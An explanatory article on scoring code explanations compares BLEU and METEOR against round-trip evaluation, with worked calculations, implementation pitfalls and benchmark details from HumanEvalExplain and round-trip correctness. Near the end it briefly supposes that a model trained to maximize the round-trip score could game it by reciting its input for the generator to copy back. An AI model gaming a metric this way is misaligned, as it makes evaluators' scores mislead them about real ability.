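# Why BLEU and METEOR can mis-rank code explanations, and how round-trip evaluation compares

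## What does it mean to score a code explanation?

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does. It can be one line above a function or several paragraphs about a whole program. Short explanations are usually called code summaries, and generating them automatically is called code summarization. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviews 29 studies of the task, more than twenty of which dealt with single functions. Programmers want these explanations for documentation, onboarding new colleagues and code review.

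Programmers also write such explanations themselves. In Python, the description at the top of a function is called a docstring, and it often includes a few example calls with their results. Researchers commonly score a model's explanation by comparing it with a human-written text about the same code, called the reference, which is usually the docstring. A score computed this way is called a text metric. BLEU and METEOR, two of the most widely used text metrics, both rise as the explanation shares more words with the reference.

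Round-trip evaluation needs no reference explanation. A model writes a new function from the explanation, without seeing the original code, and a computer then checks whether the new function behaves like the original.

The alternative to either method is to ask programmers to rate the explanations. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, note that expert ratings are expensive, slow to collect and hard to reproduce. A team that compares ten models on 164 functions has 1,640 explanations to judge, and has to judge them all again after changing a prompt. Robinson and Kummerfeld also note that, outside research, a score that needs no reference could flag poor documentation in an existing code base, where the docstring being checked would otherwise serve as the reference.

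Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, note that software tools now also feed code summaries to language models that translate a function into another programming language, write tests for it or hunt for a bug. Whoever builds such a tool must choose among candidate summaries that no person will read. Dristi and Dwyer found that a summary's concision and fluency, two qualities developers value, had little to do with how well models performed on four programming tasks. A score for an explanation therefore always depends on what the explanation is for, and the summary a programmer prefers may not be the one that helps a model.

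### Where the scores came from

Text metrics came to this field from machine translation. Early comment generators filled in templates using hand-written rules. When public repositories made code and comments available in bulk, researchers began to treat a comment as a translation of the code into English. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) examined four of the resulting datasets, including CodeNN, which paired code snippets from the question site Stack Overflow with the titles of the questions, and DeepCom, which held 69,708 Java methods with their comments. The original work on all four used BLEU to score its systems. *Code Attention* (2017), which described its task as "translating" code to comments, used both BLEU and METEOR, and *ComFormer* (2021) named neural machine translation research as the source of its measures.

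BLEU tracks human judgments of translation quality well, but Gros and colleagues doubted that commenting code is similar enough to translation for this to carry over. Comments are far more repetitive than ordinary English, with frequent openings such as "returns the". Small edits to code can also completely change its meaning, and therefore the correct comment. For example, replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign and a 0 with a 1 can turn a sum into a factorial.

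Researchers who generate code rather than comments had by then begun to abandon word matching. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that comparing a generated program with a reference solution fails to account for the enormous number of different programs that do the same job, so they ran the programs instead. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to explanations by having a model explain a function, then rebuild it from that explanation and the function's opening line. Their benchmark, HumanEvalExplain, has 164 problems in each of six programming languages.

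Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at ten new code summarization papers from 2024. Six still relied only on n-gram metrics, which count shared runs of n consecutive words. Three added scores that compare numerical representations of the two texts, and one used human judges alone. *CL4SE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several software engineering tasks, runs generated code against tests but scores generated summaries with BLEU, METEOR and two similar metrics.

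### One function, two explanations

The functions in HumanEvalExplain come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because models train on much of the public code on GitHub, which contains many solutions to existing exercises. Each problem has a signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring, a working body and a set of tests.

The first problem is `has_close_elements(numbers, threshold)`. The function compares each number in the list with every other, returning True as soon as it finds two that differ by less than the threshold and False if it finds none. The docstring reads "Check if in given list of numbers, are any two numbers closer to each ..." The English is rough, but a text metric compares explanations with that exact wording. The docstring also gives two example calls. The list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.5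 gives False, since its closest numbers are 1 apart. The list [1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0] with a threshold of 0.3 gives True, since 2.8 and 3.0 are only 0.2 apart.

Now consider two explanations of this function. Both are inventions for the sake of illustration, not the output of any model.

> **A:** "Returns True when some pair of elements differs by less than the threshold, otherwise False."
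>
> **B:** "Check if in given list of numbers, are any two numbers further from each other than given threshold."

A is correct but shares only the words "of", "than" and "threshold" with the docstring's sentence. B copies that sentence except for two of its eighteen words, with "further from" in place of "closer to", and this change makes it wrong. In the first example call, 1.0 and 3.0 are further apart than 0.5, so a function that followed B would return True where the real one returns False. In the second call, both functions would return True, so a check on a single input may miss the fault.

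That is why programmers test a function on several inputs. A unit test is a small program that runs a function on a known input and checks the output. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, and `has_close_elements` has seven. One uses the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2] with a threshold of 0.3, where the right answer is True, and another uses the same list with a threshold of 0.05, where it is False. The right answer is True in four of the seven tests and False in the other three.

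From unit tests comes the score that round-trip evaluation borrows from code generation. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that a single generated program passes all the unit tests for its problem. There is no partial credit, so a function that passes four of the seven tests above counts as a failure, exactly like one that passes none. Chen and colleagues define the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes. They have the model write n programs for a problem, count the c programs that pass every test, and compute

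pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k programs in a random draw are failures. With k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, the plain share of programs that pass. Muennighoff and colleagues had most models write 20 programs per problem, so 7 successes in 20 would give a pass@1 of 0.35 for that problem. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

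### What "mis-rank" can mean

A score that places B above A has mis-ranked them, and anyone can confirm this by reading the function. Published studies rarely allow such a direct check. They report averages over hundreds of texts, and often they compare one automatic score with another. When two scores disagree about an order, at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

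To put a number on such agreement, researchers use a rank correlation, most often Spearman's coefficient. It discards the scores themselves and keeps only the order. For n items without ties, let d be the difference between an item's place in one ranking and its place in the other; the coefficient is then

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose BLEU ranks four explanations 1, 2, 3, 4, and tests on the rebuilt code rank them 2, 1, 3, 4. The sum of d² is 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and a value near 0 means that an item's position in one ranking barely predicts its position in the other. Robinson and Kummerfeld prefer this coefficient to Pearson correlation because it does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Dristi and Dwyer add that the scores they compare have different ranges and need not be linearly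 related. They also warn that when the outcome is pass or fail, many items tie, and the coefficient may understate a real connection.

The claim that BLEU mis-ranks code explanations can be about how it ranks individual explanations, models or programming languages, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

A and B illustrate the claim about single texts, and Dristi and Dwyer come near to testing it. In one experiment, three models each wrote Java versions of Python functions, working from 1,414 summaries that language models had written. They then correlated each summary's BLEU or METEOR score with whether the Java version worked. The coefficient was −0.09 for BLEU (in its usual form, which counts runs of up to four words) and −0.01 for METEOR, so on this task sorting the summaries by either metric was about as useful as ordering them at random. This differs from the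 A and B case because the summaries describe up to 100 different functions, and some functions are easier to translate whatever the summary. The coefficient therefore reflects both the quality of the text and the difficulty of the code.

Laboratories compare models by their average scores, so a metric can put many individual explanations in the wrong order and still rank the models correctly, provided its errors affect all models similarly and cancel out. They will not cancel if the metric favors one model's style. For example, a model that phrases its explanations like docstrings would gain a little on every function, whether or not the explanations were right. To show that BLEU ranks models incorrectly, a researcher needs BLEU scores and test results for several models on the same functions. Muennighoff and colleagues have the test results. On the Python part of HumanEvalExplain, GPT-4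 reached a pass@1 of 64.6%, their own model OctoCoder 35.1% and WizardCoder 32.5%. But they computed BLEU and METEOR only for OctoCoder, so their results can't show whether either metric would rank the models differently from the tests.

They compared one model, OctoCoder, across six programming languages. Its explanations of Rust code came last by pass@1 but first by METEOR and by BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts single words. These rankings conflict, but they rank languages rather than individual explanations. Python and Rust also differ in the docstrings used as references and in how well the model writes code from an explanation. The ranking of languages can therefore reverse even if no metric scores a text like B above a text like A.

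## How do BLEU and METEOR score an explanation against a docstring?

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 because having people judge machine translations was slow and expensive. BLEU measures how much of a candidate text, here a model's explanation, also appears word for word in a reference, here the docstring.

### BLEU

BLEU first computes n-gram precision, the fraction of n-word sequences in the explanation that also occur in the docstring. This gives p₁ for single words, p₂ for word pairs, and so on up to p₄.

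A run can match no more often than it occurs in the docstring, a limit called clipping. Without clipping, the useless explanation "numbers numbers numbers numbers" for `has_close_elements` would have a p₁ of 1, because "numbers" occurs in the docstring. The docstring's sentence contains the word only twice, so clipping allows two matches out of four, and p₁ is 0.5.

Precision also favors very short texts. The explanation "given threshold" consists of two words that stand side by side in the docstring, so its words and its only word pair all match. To counter this, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which depends on the length c of the explanation and the length r of the docstring:

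BP = min(1, exp(1 − r/c))

The penalty is 1, meaning no reduction, when the explanation is at least as long as the docstring. For "given threshold" against an 18-word sentence it is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The complete score combines the penalty with the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

This is the usual form, BLEU-4. BLEU-1, one of the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues computed for OctoCoder, is BP × p₁. Papers often multiply the score by 100, so 0.78 appears as 78 and a difference of 0.01 is one point.

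Explanations A and B are scored here against the first sentence of the docstring, in lower case and without punctuation. B, the wrong explanation, has 18 words, the same number as the docstring's sentence, and 16 of them match. Its two altered words are adjacent, so three of its 17 word pairs, four of its 16 three-word runs and five of its 15 four-word runs don't match. The precisions are therefore 16/18, 14/17, 12/16 and 10/15. Their product is 0.366 and the brevity penalty is 1, so B's BLEU-4 is the fourth root of 0.366, which is 0.78.

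A, the correct explanation, has 15 words, three of which match the docstring, so p₁ is 3/15. None of its word pairs occurs in the docstring, so p₂ is 0, which makes the whole product, and therefore A's BLEU-4, 0. A's BLEU-1 is 0.16, which is 3/15 times a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 18/15). B's BLEU-1 is 0.89.

The formula could not have corrected this result, because it treats "closer" and "further" like any other pair of different words and has no access to the code. According to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), BLEU can assess the syntax and structure of generated code but not its logical correctness, and it handles comments and documentation poorly.

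### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several weaknesses of BLEU, mainly its lack of recall, the share of the reference's words that the candidate covers. BLEU leaves recall out because it is unclear how to count it against several reference translations at once, and uses a brevity penalty as a rough substitute. This difficulty hardly arises for code explanations, since a function normally has just one docstring. Banerjee and Lavie also objected that longer n-grams measure word order only indirectly, and that the geometric mean can make a single sentence's score meaningless, as it does for A.

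METEOR therefore begins by pairing individual words. Each word in the explanation can pair with at most one word in the docstring, and the pairing proceeds in stages:

1. The exact stage pairs identical words.
2. The stem stage takes the words still unpaired and strips their endings with the Porter stemmer, a standard program for this, so that "computers" can pair with "computer".
3. The synonym stage pairs leftover words that WordNet, a lexical database, lists as having a meaning in common.

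At each stage METEOR keeps the largest possible set of pairs. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross when they come in one order in the explanation and the opposite order in the docstring. This rule decides, for example, which "numbers" in B goes with which "numbers" in the docstring.

Precision P is the number of paired words divided by the length of the explanation, and recall R is the same number divided by the length of the docstring. The two combine into a mean that leans heavily toward recall:

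Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Word order enters through chunks. A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and METEOR divides the paired words into as few chunks as it can. The fragmentation penalty and the final score are

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

If no two paired words are adjacent in both texts, there are as many chunks as matches and the score is halved.

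B has 16 exact matches, so P and R are both 16/18 and Fmean is 0.889. The matches form two chunks, one of eleven words up to "numbers" and one of five words from "each" to "threshold". The penalty is 0.5 × (2/16)³, about 0.001, so B's METEOR score is 0.89.

For A, P is 3/15 and R is 3/18, which gives an Fmean of 0.169. The three matching words are isolated, so they form three chunks, the penalty is 0.5, and the score is 0.085. Stemming adds no matches. Even if the synonym stage matched "pair" with "two", A's score would rise only to 0.11.

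These hand counts include matches on stop words, which are mostly function words such as "of" and "than". Banerjee and Lavie skipped stop words in one experiment that used exact matching alone. Under that rule, A keeps a single match and its score falls to 0.03. B's score falls to about 0.39 if the stop list covers "if", "in", "of", "are", "any", "each", "other" and "than", but it is still much higher than A's.

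METEOR's weight on recall matters most for models that write long explanations. If B had 15 more words, none of them in the docstring, its BLEU-4 would drop from 0.78 to 0.41, because every precision would have a larger denominator. Its METEOR score would only drop from 0.89 to 0.82. A wordy model can therefore score much lower than a terse one on BLEU but almost as high on METEOR, even when their explanations contain the same facts.

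Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on translations into English. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.817 and METEOR's was 0.964. Recall alone reached 0.941. METEOR's correlation was much weaker for single sentences, averaging 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on the Arabic, partly because the judges disagreed with one another.

### A correct explanation that uses every word of the docstring

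A loses because it shares almost no wording with the docstring. But a correct explanation can lose to B on BLEU even when it uses exactly the docstring's words. Here is a third invented explanation, which mends the docstring's grammar by moving "are" three places to the right:

> **C:** "Check if in given list of numbers, any two numbers are closer to each other than given threshold."

All 18 of C's words match, so p₁ is 1. The moved word breaks runs at its old and new positions, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ are 15/17, 11/16 and 8/15. C's BLEU-4 is 0.75, just below B's 0.78. B scores higher because its error, though it reverses the meaning, is in one place and breaks five four-word runs, while C's harmless change of word order breaks seven.

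METEOR correctly ranks C above B. C has perfect precision and recall, and the penalty for its four chunks lowers its score by about half a percent, so it scores 0.99 against B's 0.89. C's lead depends on METEOR's parameters, which have changed more than once.

Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, rewrote the formulas with three adjustable numbers:

Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

Penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

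The 2005 formulas correspond to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5, which came from early experiments. Lavie and Agarwal then searched for the values that made the scores agree best with human judgments of Arabic-to-English translations. For the sum of adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency, they found α = 0.81, β = 0.83 and γ = 0.28.

Later versions also matched phrases that a large table lists as paraphrases. *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) filtered that table to make it more precise, gave inexact matches less credit than exact ones, and gave content words three times the weight of function words. For ranking English translations, it used α = 0.85, β = 0.20 and γ = 0.60. Because the exponent β is so small, even a little fragmentation lowers the score substantially. B's two chunks reduce its score by 40%, compared with 0.1% in the 2005 version.

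The table gives the scores of the three explanations under each set of parameters, with exact matches only and equal weight for all words.

| Parameters | A (correct, own words) | B (wrong) | C (correct, reordered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.085 | 0.888 | 0.995 |
| 2007 | 0.124 | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| 2011, ranking version | 0.068 | 0.537 | 0.556 |

A stays last throughout, and C's lead over B shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.02. A METEOR score of 0.54 could be mediocre under one version and close to the best available under another, so a paper that reports METEOR needs to give the version. All these settings were fitted to judgments of translations, not code explanations.

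### Leaving the example calls in the reference

So far the reference has been one sentence, but the actual docstring of `has_close_elements` also contains two example calls with their results. If decimal numbers and the function's name each count as one word, these examples lengthen the reference from 18 words to 33.

B's precisions do not change, but BLEU's brevity penalty is now exp(1 − 33/18), or 0.43, which lowers its BLEU-4 from 0.78 to 0.34. Even an explanation that repeated the docstring's sentence exactly would score only 0.43. METEOR's recall term has a similar effect, lowering B's score from 0.89 to 0.51.

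A gains two matches because "true" and "false" now appear in the reference as the results of the calls. These matches are unrelated to A's meaning and too scattered to raise its scores. A's BLEU-4 is still 0, its BLEU-1 falls to 0.10 because of the heavier brevity penalty, and its METEOR score falls to 0.080. B still scores higher than A on both metrics, but by less than before.

Padding also raises the score against the longer reference. Adding those 15 irrelevant words to B makes it as long as the reference, so it avoids the brevity penalty and its BLEU-4 rises from 0.34 to 0.41. Against the one-sentence reference, the same padding cut the score almost in half. A long-winded model can therefore gain or lose on BLEU depending on whether somebody removed the example calls before scoring.

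### Scoring one explanation or a whole test set

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole collections of text. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matching runs and the total runs across all the explanations in a test set, then computes the four precisions and the brevity penalty. Sentence-level BLEU scores each explanation separately and averages the scores.

If A and B form a test set of two, each paired with the docstring's sentence, sentence-level BLEU is the average of 0 and 0.78, which is 0.39. Corpus-level BLEU pools the precisions, giving 19/33, 14/31, 12/29 and 10/27, and with a brevity penalty of 0.91 the score is 0.41. Corpus-level BLEU gives more weight to longer explanations, and it counts A's three matching words even though A's own score is 0.

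Code summaries are short, and many share no four-word sequence with the reference, so sentence-level BLEU gives good and bad ones the same score of 0. Smoothing avoids this by replacing the zero counts with small values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven ways of doing this. The table below applies several of them to A and B, and its last row shows the result of a programming error.

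| Treatment of zero counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.78 |
| Put 0.1 in place of each zero | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Put 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 in place of successive zeros | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| The same idea, scaled by the length of the text | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals, except for single words | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Length-scaled method as older NLTK versions computed it | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Many code summarization papers use the BLEU functions in NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit), a popular Python package. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, found that NLTK versions 3.2.2 to 3.4 implemented the length-scaled method incorrectly, which always inflated the score. The faulty formula gives A a word-pair precision of 0.35, even though none of A's word pairs match and its single-word precision is only 0.20. Version 3.5 had a different fault and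 could return precisions above 700% for very short texts. Shi and colleagues reported the problem and wrote the fix included in version 3.6.

Chen and Cherry measured how smoothing affects agreement with human judges using Kendall's coefficient, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For single sentences translated into English, the coefficient rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. For whole translation systems, smoothing made no difference, and Spearman's coefficient was 0.887 in every case. All seven methods give a low score to a sentence that needs smoothing, so the systems' average scores keep their order.

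### Several metrics under one name

The scores also depend on what counts as a word. If punctuation marks count, A's BLEU-1 rises from 0.16 to 0.25 because A shares a comma and a full stop with the docstring. The problem is worse for code explanations because they often mention identifiers. Gros and colleagues compare "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". If a program splits the phrases only at spaces, they share one two-word sequence and nothing longer. If it also counts each parenthesis as a word, they share three two-word sequences, two three-word sequences and one four-word sequence. This changes the score by more than 15 points under one common variant of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

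Translation researchers had run into the same problem. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that scores differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because people split and normalized the reference differently. Post created SacreBLEU, a tool that does its own splitting and doesn't let users choose how to process the reference. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published scores. In code summarization, researchers have often used whatever script came with an earlier paper.

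Gros and colleagues ran seven such implementations on the same 5,000 pairs of comments, each pair describing two different Java methods from one class. The scores ranged from 21.2 to 24.8, a spread they considered large compared with the gains new papers were reporting. The scores are also high for comments that describe different code.

In the fullest comparison, Shi and colleagues trained five summarization models on the same data and scored their output with six variants of BLEU. The test set was TL-CodeSum, a collection of Java methods with one-sentence summaries. Two of the models, CodeNN and Deepcom, share their names with the datasets they were introduced with. Astattgru reads a method's syntax tree as well as its text. NCS uses the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Rencos finds the most similar method in its training data and uses it as a guide. All five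 are small and predate current language models.

| Variant | Calculation | Rencos | NCS | CodeNN | Astattgru | Deepcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-DM | sentence, no smoothing, old NLTK | 58.64 | 57.08 | 51.98 | 50.87 | 40.18 |
| BLEU-DC | sentence, length-scaled, old NLTK | 47.78 | 45.97 | 36.50 | 35.77 | 24.46 |
| BLEU-NCS | sentence, add 1 throughout | 47.17 | 45.51 | 33.78 | 32.64 | 22.26 |
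| BLEU-CN | sentence, add 1 except for single words | 46.75 | 45.19 | 33.07 | 31.98 | 21.18 |
| BLEU-FC | corpus, no smoothing | 41.01 | 36.89 | 26.04 | 27.11 | 12.14 |
| BLEU-RC | sentence, no smoothing | 40.39 | 38.37 | 26.32 | 25.87 | 13.74 |

The same Deepcom summaries score anywhere from 12.14 to 40.18, depending on the BLEU variant. On Google's published scale for interpreting BLEU, that range runs from "hard to get the gist" to "high quality translations". BLEU-DM and BLEU-RC are meant to be the same calculation, but the old NLTK code behind BLEU-DM skipped any n-gram precision that was zero and averaged the rest. This alone raised CodeNN's score from 26.32 to 51.98.

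The order of the models is much steadier than their scores. Shi and colleagues note that the ranking is not consistent across variants, but only one pair of models swaps places. CodeNN beats Astattgru under five variants and loses to it under corpus-level BLEU, 26.04 to 27.11. Rencos comes first and NCS second under every variant. Rencos also leads under all six variants on a copy of the test set without duplicates, so the study offers no case in which the choice of BLEU variant changes the winner.

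The variants cause errors when people compare scores from different papers. Deepcom's original paper reported a BLEU score of 38.17 and Astattgru's reported 19.61, which made Deepcom look far better, but the papers used different variants and different data. When Shi and colleagues put both models through the same test, Astattgru won under all six variants. They also found papers that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier work that used a different implementation. They advise reporting the level, the smoothing method and the software version, and they recommend sentence-level BLEU with length-scaled smoothing, the variant that came closest to the ratings of five human annotators.

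The dataset did change the winner. With the corrected software, Rencos led on TL-CodeSum with 42.46 against 39.50 for NCS. On Funcom, a collection of about two million Java methods, NCS led with 18.07, and Rencos, at 15.47, fell just behind Astattgru. On a third dataset, CodeSearchNet, Rencos and NCS were level at about 6.7. About 20% of TL-CodeSum consists of exact copies, which likely helps Rencos because it looks up similar methods and can find a test method in its training data. Under corpus-level BLEU, removing the copies cut Rencos from 41.01 to 22.98. It still beat NCS, which fell to 18.37, so duplicates can't fully explain why the winner changed.

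## How does round-trip evaluation score the same explanation?

BLEU and METEOR scores depend only on the explanation and the docstring, not on the code. Round-trip evaluation uses the code instead of the docstring's wording. An explainer model describes a function, and a generator model rebuilds the function from that description. The same model can do both jobs. HumanEvalExplain is a useful example because Muennighoff and colleagues published their prompts and several complete round trips, including failed ones.

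### HumanEvalExplain step by step

For `has_close_elements` in Python, one round trip goes like this:

1. The explainer receives the function's header and its correct body, but not the docstring. The prompt calls for a concise description "using at most 213 characters".
2. A script deletes from the description any passage of 20 or more characters that also appears in the solution, and cuts off whatever exceeds the limit.
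3. The same model starts afresh, without the earlier exchange. It receives the description, the instruction "Write functional code in Python according to the description" and the function's header, and it writes the body.
4. A computer runs the seven unit tests on the new function. The trip succeeds only if all seven pass.

Most of these rules stop a model from scoring well without explaining anything. An explainer given the docstring could repeat it, and a generator given the original code could copy that and ignore the description.

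The deletion rule is meant to stop models from copying the solution into the description. A copy would be a perfect guide for rebuilding the function, but it wouldn't explain it. Under the rule, a model that answers with code loses most of it. The line `if distance < threshold:` has 24 characters and is deleted, while `return True` has 11 and stays. Muennighoff and colleagues show the effect on StarCoder, a model that mainly continues code. Instead of describing a Java function called `histogram`, StarCoder reproduced parts of it. One of the fragments that survived set a variable `t` to zero, and from these fragments StarCoder wrote a function that counts how often the letter "t" occurs. The rule can miss copies of very short functions. The whole solution to `car_race_collision`, another of the 164 problems, is `return n**2`, so a model could copy it in full.

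The length limit prevents a related trick, putting every line of the code into words. Muennighoff and colleagues set the limit to the length of the docstring, including example calls. In `has_close_elements`, the docstring's descriptive sentence takes up 97 characters and the two calls with their results take up 116, so the explainer can use more than twice as many characters as that sentence. Explanation A has 92 characters and B has 100.

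The length limit for an explanation depends on the length of the docstring, so it is tighter in some languages than in others. Python docstrings in the benchmark average 354 characters, while Rust docstrings average 231 because they leave out the example calls. The average Rust solution is almost twice as long as the Python one (339 characters against 181), so an explainer has to describe more code in less space. This may account for part of OctoCoder's low pass@1 on Rust. The shortest Rust docstring has 23 characters, enough for about four words.

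Some models wrote too little for the character limit and others too much. BLOOMZ, a large multilingual model, had 218 characters to describe a JavaScript function that collects whichever of 2, 4, 6 and 8 lie between two numbers a and b. It wrote "Generate a list of integers from a to b." The function rebuilt from that description collected every integer in the range and failed. StarChat-β, a chat model, had 296 characters for a C++ function that counts certain numbers in a list. It described the libraries the code imports and a programming puzzle that does not exist, and the limit cut it off mid-sentence before it explained what the function computes. A HumanEvalExplain score therefore depends partly on how well a model controls the length of its answers, not just on how well it understands code.

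The header in step 3 specifies the function's name and the order of its inputs so that the tests can call the new function, since A includes neither. The header also gives the generator a hint, because a name like `has_close_elements` reveals much of what the function should do.

A language model chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the most likely choices. Muennighoff and colleagues set it to 0.2, which keeps the output close to the model's best guess. They also limited each choice to the most likely words that together hold 95% of the probability. Most models had 20 attempts per problem, so that one lucky or unlucky program could not decide the result. GPT-4 had only one, which cut its cost by a factor of 20. To justify this, they compared one attempt with 20 and found that GPT-4's pass@1 varied only from 75.0% to 75.2%.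 But they made that comparison on a different task, writing code from human docstrings, which has no explanation step to add variation.

Muennighoff and colleagues also read each model's first ten Python explanations and disqualified any model that had written no real explanation. StarCoder and CodeGeeX2 had produced only code, so they assigned both models a score of 0 in all six languages rather than a measured pass rate. When they instead prompted StarCoder to fill in a missing docstring, it reached 19.4% on Python.

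### The outcome for A and B

A generator that follows explanation A ("Returns True when some pair of elements differs by less than the threshold, otherwise False") might write this:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold:
                return True
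    return False
```

The original compares every pair twice and the regenerated version compares each pair once, but the tests check only results. Similarly, in one published round trip, OctoCoder explained a Go function and then rebuilt it in a shorter, more efficient form.

This code returns the correct result for both example calls in the docstring. Code that follows explanation B uses `>` instead of `<`, so it wrongly returns True on the first call and is correct on the second only by coincidence.

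The seven unit tests separate the two programs in the same way. Every list in them contains two numbers about 4 or more apart, and no threshold is above 1.0, so the code from B always returns True, which is right in four tests and wrong in three. The code from A passes all seven, including two that use the list [1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0] with different thresholds. The smallest gap in that list is 0.9, so the answer is True for a threshold of 0.95 and False for 0.8.

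Explanation C, which repeats the docstring with one word moved, leads to the same code as A. The table shows the outcomes next to the text metrics from the previous section.

| Explanation | BLEU-4 | METEOR (2005) | Unit tests passed | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, own words) | 0 | 0.085 | 7 of 7 | pass |
| B (wrong) | 0.78 | 0.888 | 4 of 7 | fail |
| C (correct, reordered) | 0.75 | 0.995 | 7 of 7 | pass |

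Of the three methods, only the round trip puts B last, and it does not distinguish between A and C.

Round-trip evaluation can also catch smaller errors than B's. Suppose a model wrote "Checks whether two neighboring numbers in the list differ by less than the threshold." Code that follows this explanation passes both example calls, because 2.8 and 3.0 are adjacent in the second one. It fails two unit tests where the close numbers are not adjacent. In one, they are 5.9 and 5.0, with 4.0 between them. In the other, they are two 2.0s, one near the start of the list and one at the end.

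These outcomes assume a generator that does exactly what the text describes. A real generator makes mistakes of its own, and one that relied on the function's name might write correct code even from B. To score A, a researcher would have the generator write, say, 20 programs from the same text and calculate the fraction that pass. If 19 passed, A's score would be 0.95. HumanEvalExplain does not provide such a score, because its pass@1 for each function is an average over programs generated from different explanations, 20 for most models. The benchmark was built to compare models, so a study of single explanations needs to use the results of individual round trips.

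### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, put the idea into a general formula. Let x be the original code, M the explainer and M⁻¹ the generator. Let sim(x̂, x) be any measure of whether a rebuilt program x̂ does the same thing as x. Then

RTC(x) = E over y ~ M(x) of [ E over x̂ ~ M⁻¹(y) of sim(x̂, x) ]

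Here y is a description that the explainer might write, x̂ is a program that the generator might write from y, and E stands for the average over all such possibilities. Nobody can average over every possible description, so Allamanis and colleagues estimate the value from N_f descriptions and N_b programs for each:

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f × N_b)) × (sum of sim(x̂, x) over all the programs)

They used three descriptions and one program per description. With unit tests as the measure, sim is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. If an explainer's three descriptions of `has_close_elements` were A, B and C, and the generator followed each faithfully, the score would be (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

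The formula allows other measures of similarity, such as an exact match between the two programs or a word-overlap score for code. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a weak measure can make the result arbitrary. The programs generated from A and B differ in a single symbol, so a word-overlap score against the original would be almost the same for both, and the round trip would repeat the mistake that BLEU makes on the explanations. Allamanis and colleagues preferred unit tests wherever the code had them. Unit tests only sample a program's behavior, though, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

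Their settings differ from those of HumanEvalExplain. They set the explainer's temperature to 0.8 so that the three descriptions would differ, and the generator's to 0.1 so that it would write its most probable program. They capped each description at 128 characters so that models had to condense their understanding into a sentence and wordy models gained no advantage. A and B both fit within this limit. GPT-4's 127-character description of another HumanEval function, `truncate_number`, would just fit, while OctoCoder's line-by-line account of the Go function mentioned above is more than three times the limit.

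One clear benefit of a fixed cap is that it does not depend on a docstring. HumanEvalExplain ignores the docstring's wording but still needs a docstring to set its length limit. Allamanis and colleagues could use code from 58 open-source Python projects that had tests but no benchmark docstrings. They chose 5,961 passages of 32 to 384 characters. The explainer described each passage, a comment with that description replaced the passage in the file, and the generator filled in the code. Before this, the researchers deleted each candidate passage, ran the project's tests, and discarded the passage if the results stayed the same, because any description would have scored a success. This removed about 40% of the candidates.

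They used one model for both roles, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, although the formula permits two. They argue that if a poor explainer passed a vague description to a good generator, the failure would look like the generator's fault. Using one model avoids mismatches between two models, but the score still depends on both steps, so a low value could come from a bad explanation or bad code. Allamanis and colleagues list this coupling among the method's limitations. They also list the possibility that an explainer could recite its input and the generator copy it back. They consider this unlikely in models with ordinary training, but expect it could arise if someone trained a model to maximize the round-trip score. The 128-character cap would not always prevent it, since some of the passages are shorter than that.

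Random sampling makes these scores vary between runs. Allamanis and colleagues ran the HumanEval experiment ten times and found a standard deviation of 1.11 percentage points. They chose their settings under limits of time and computing power and did not explore others, but they observed that a higher generator temperature requires many more programs to keep the score stable.

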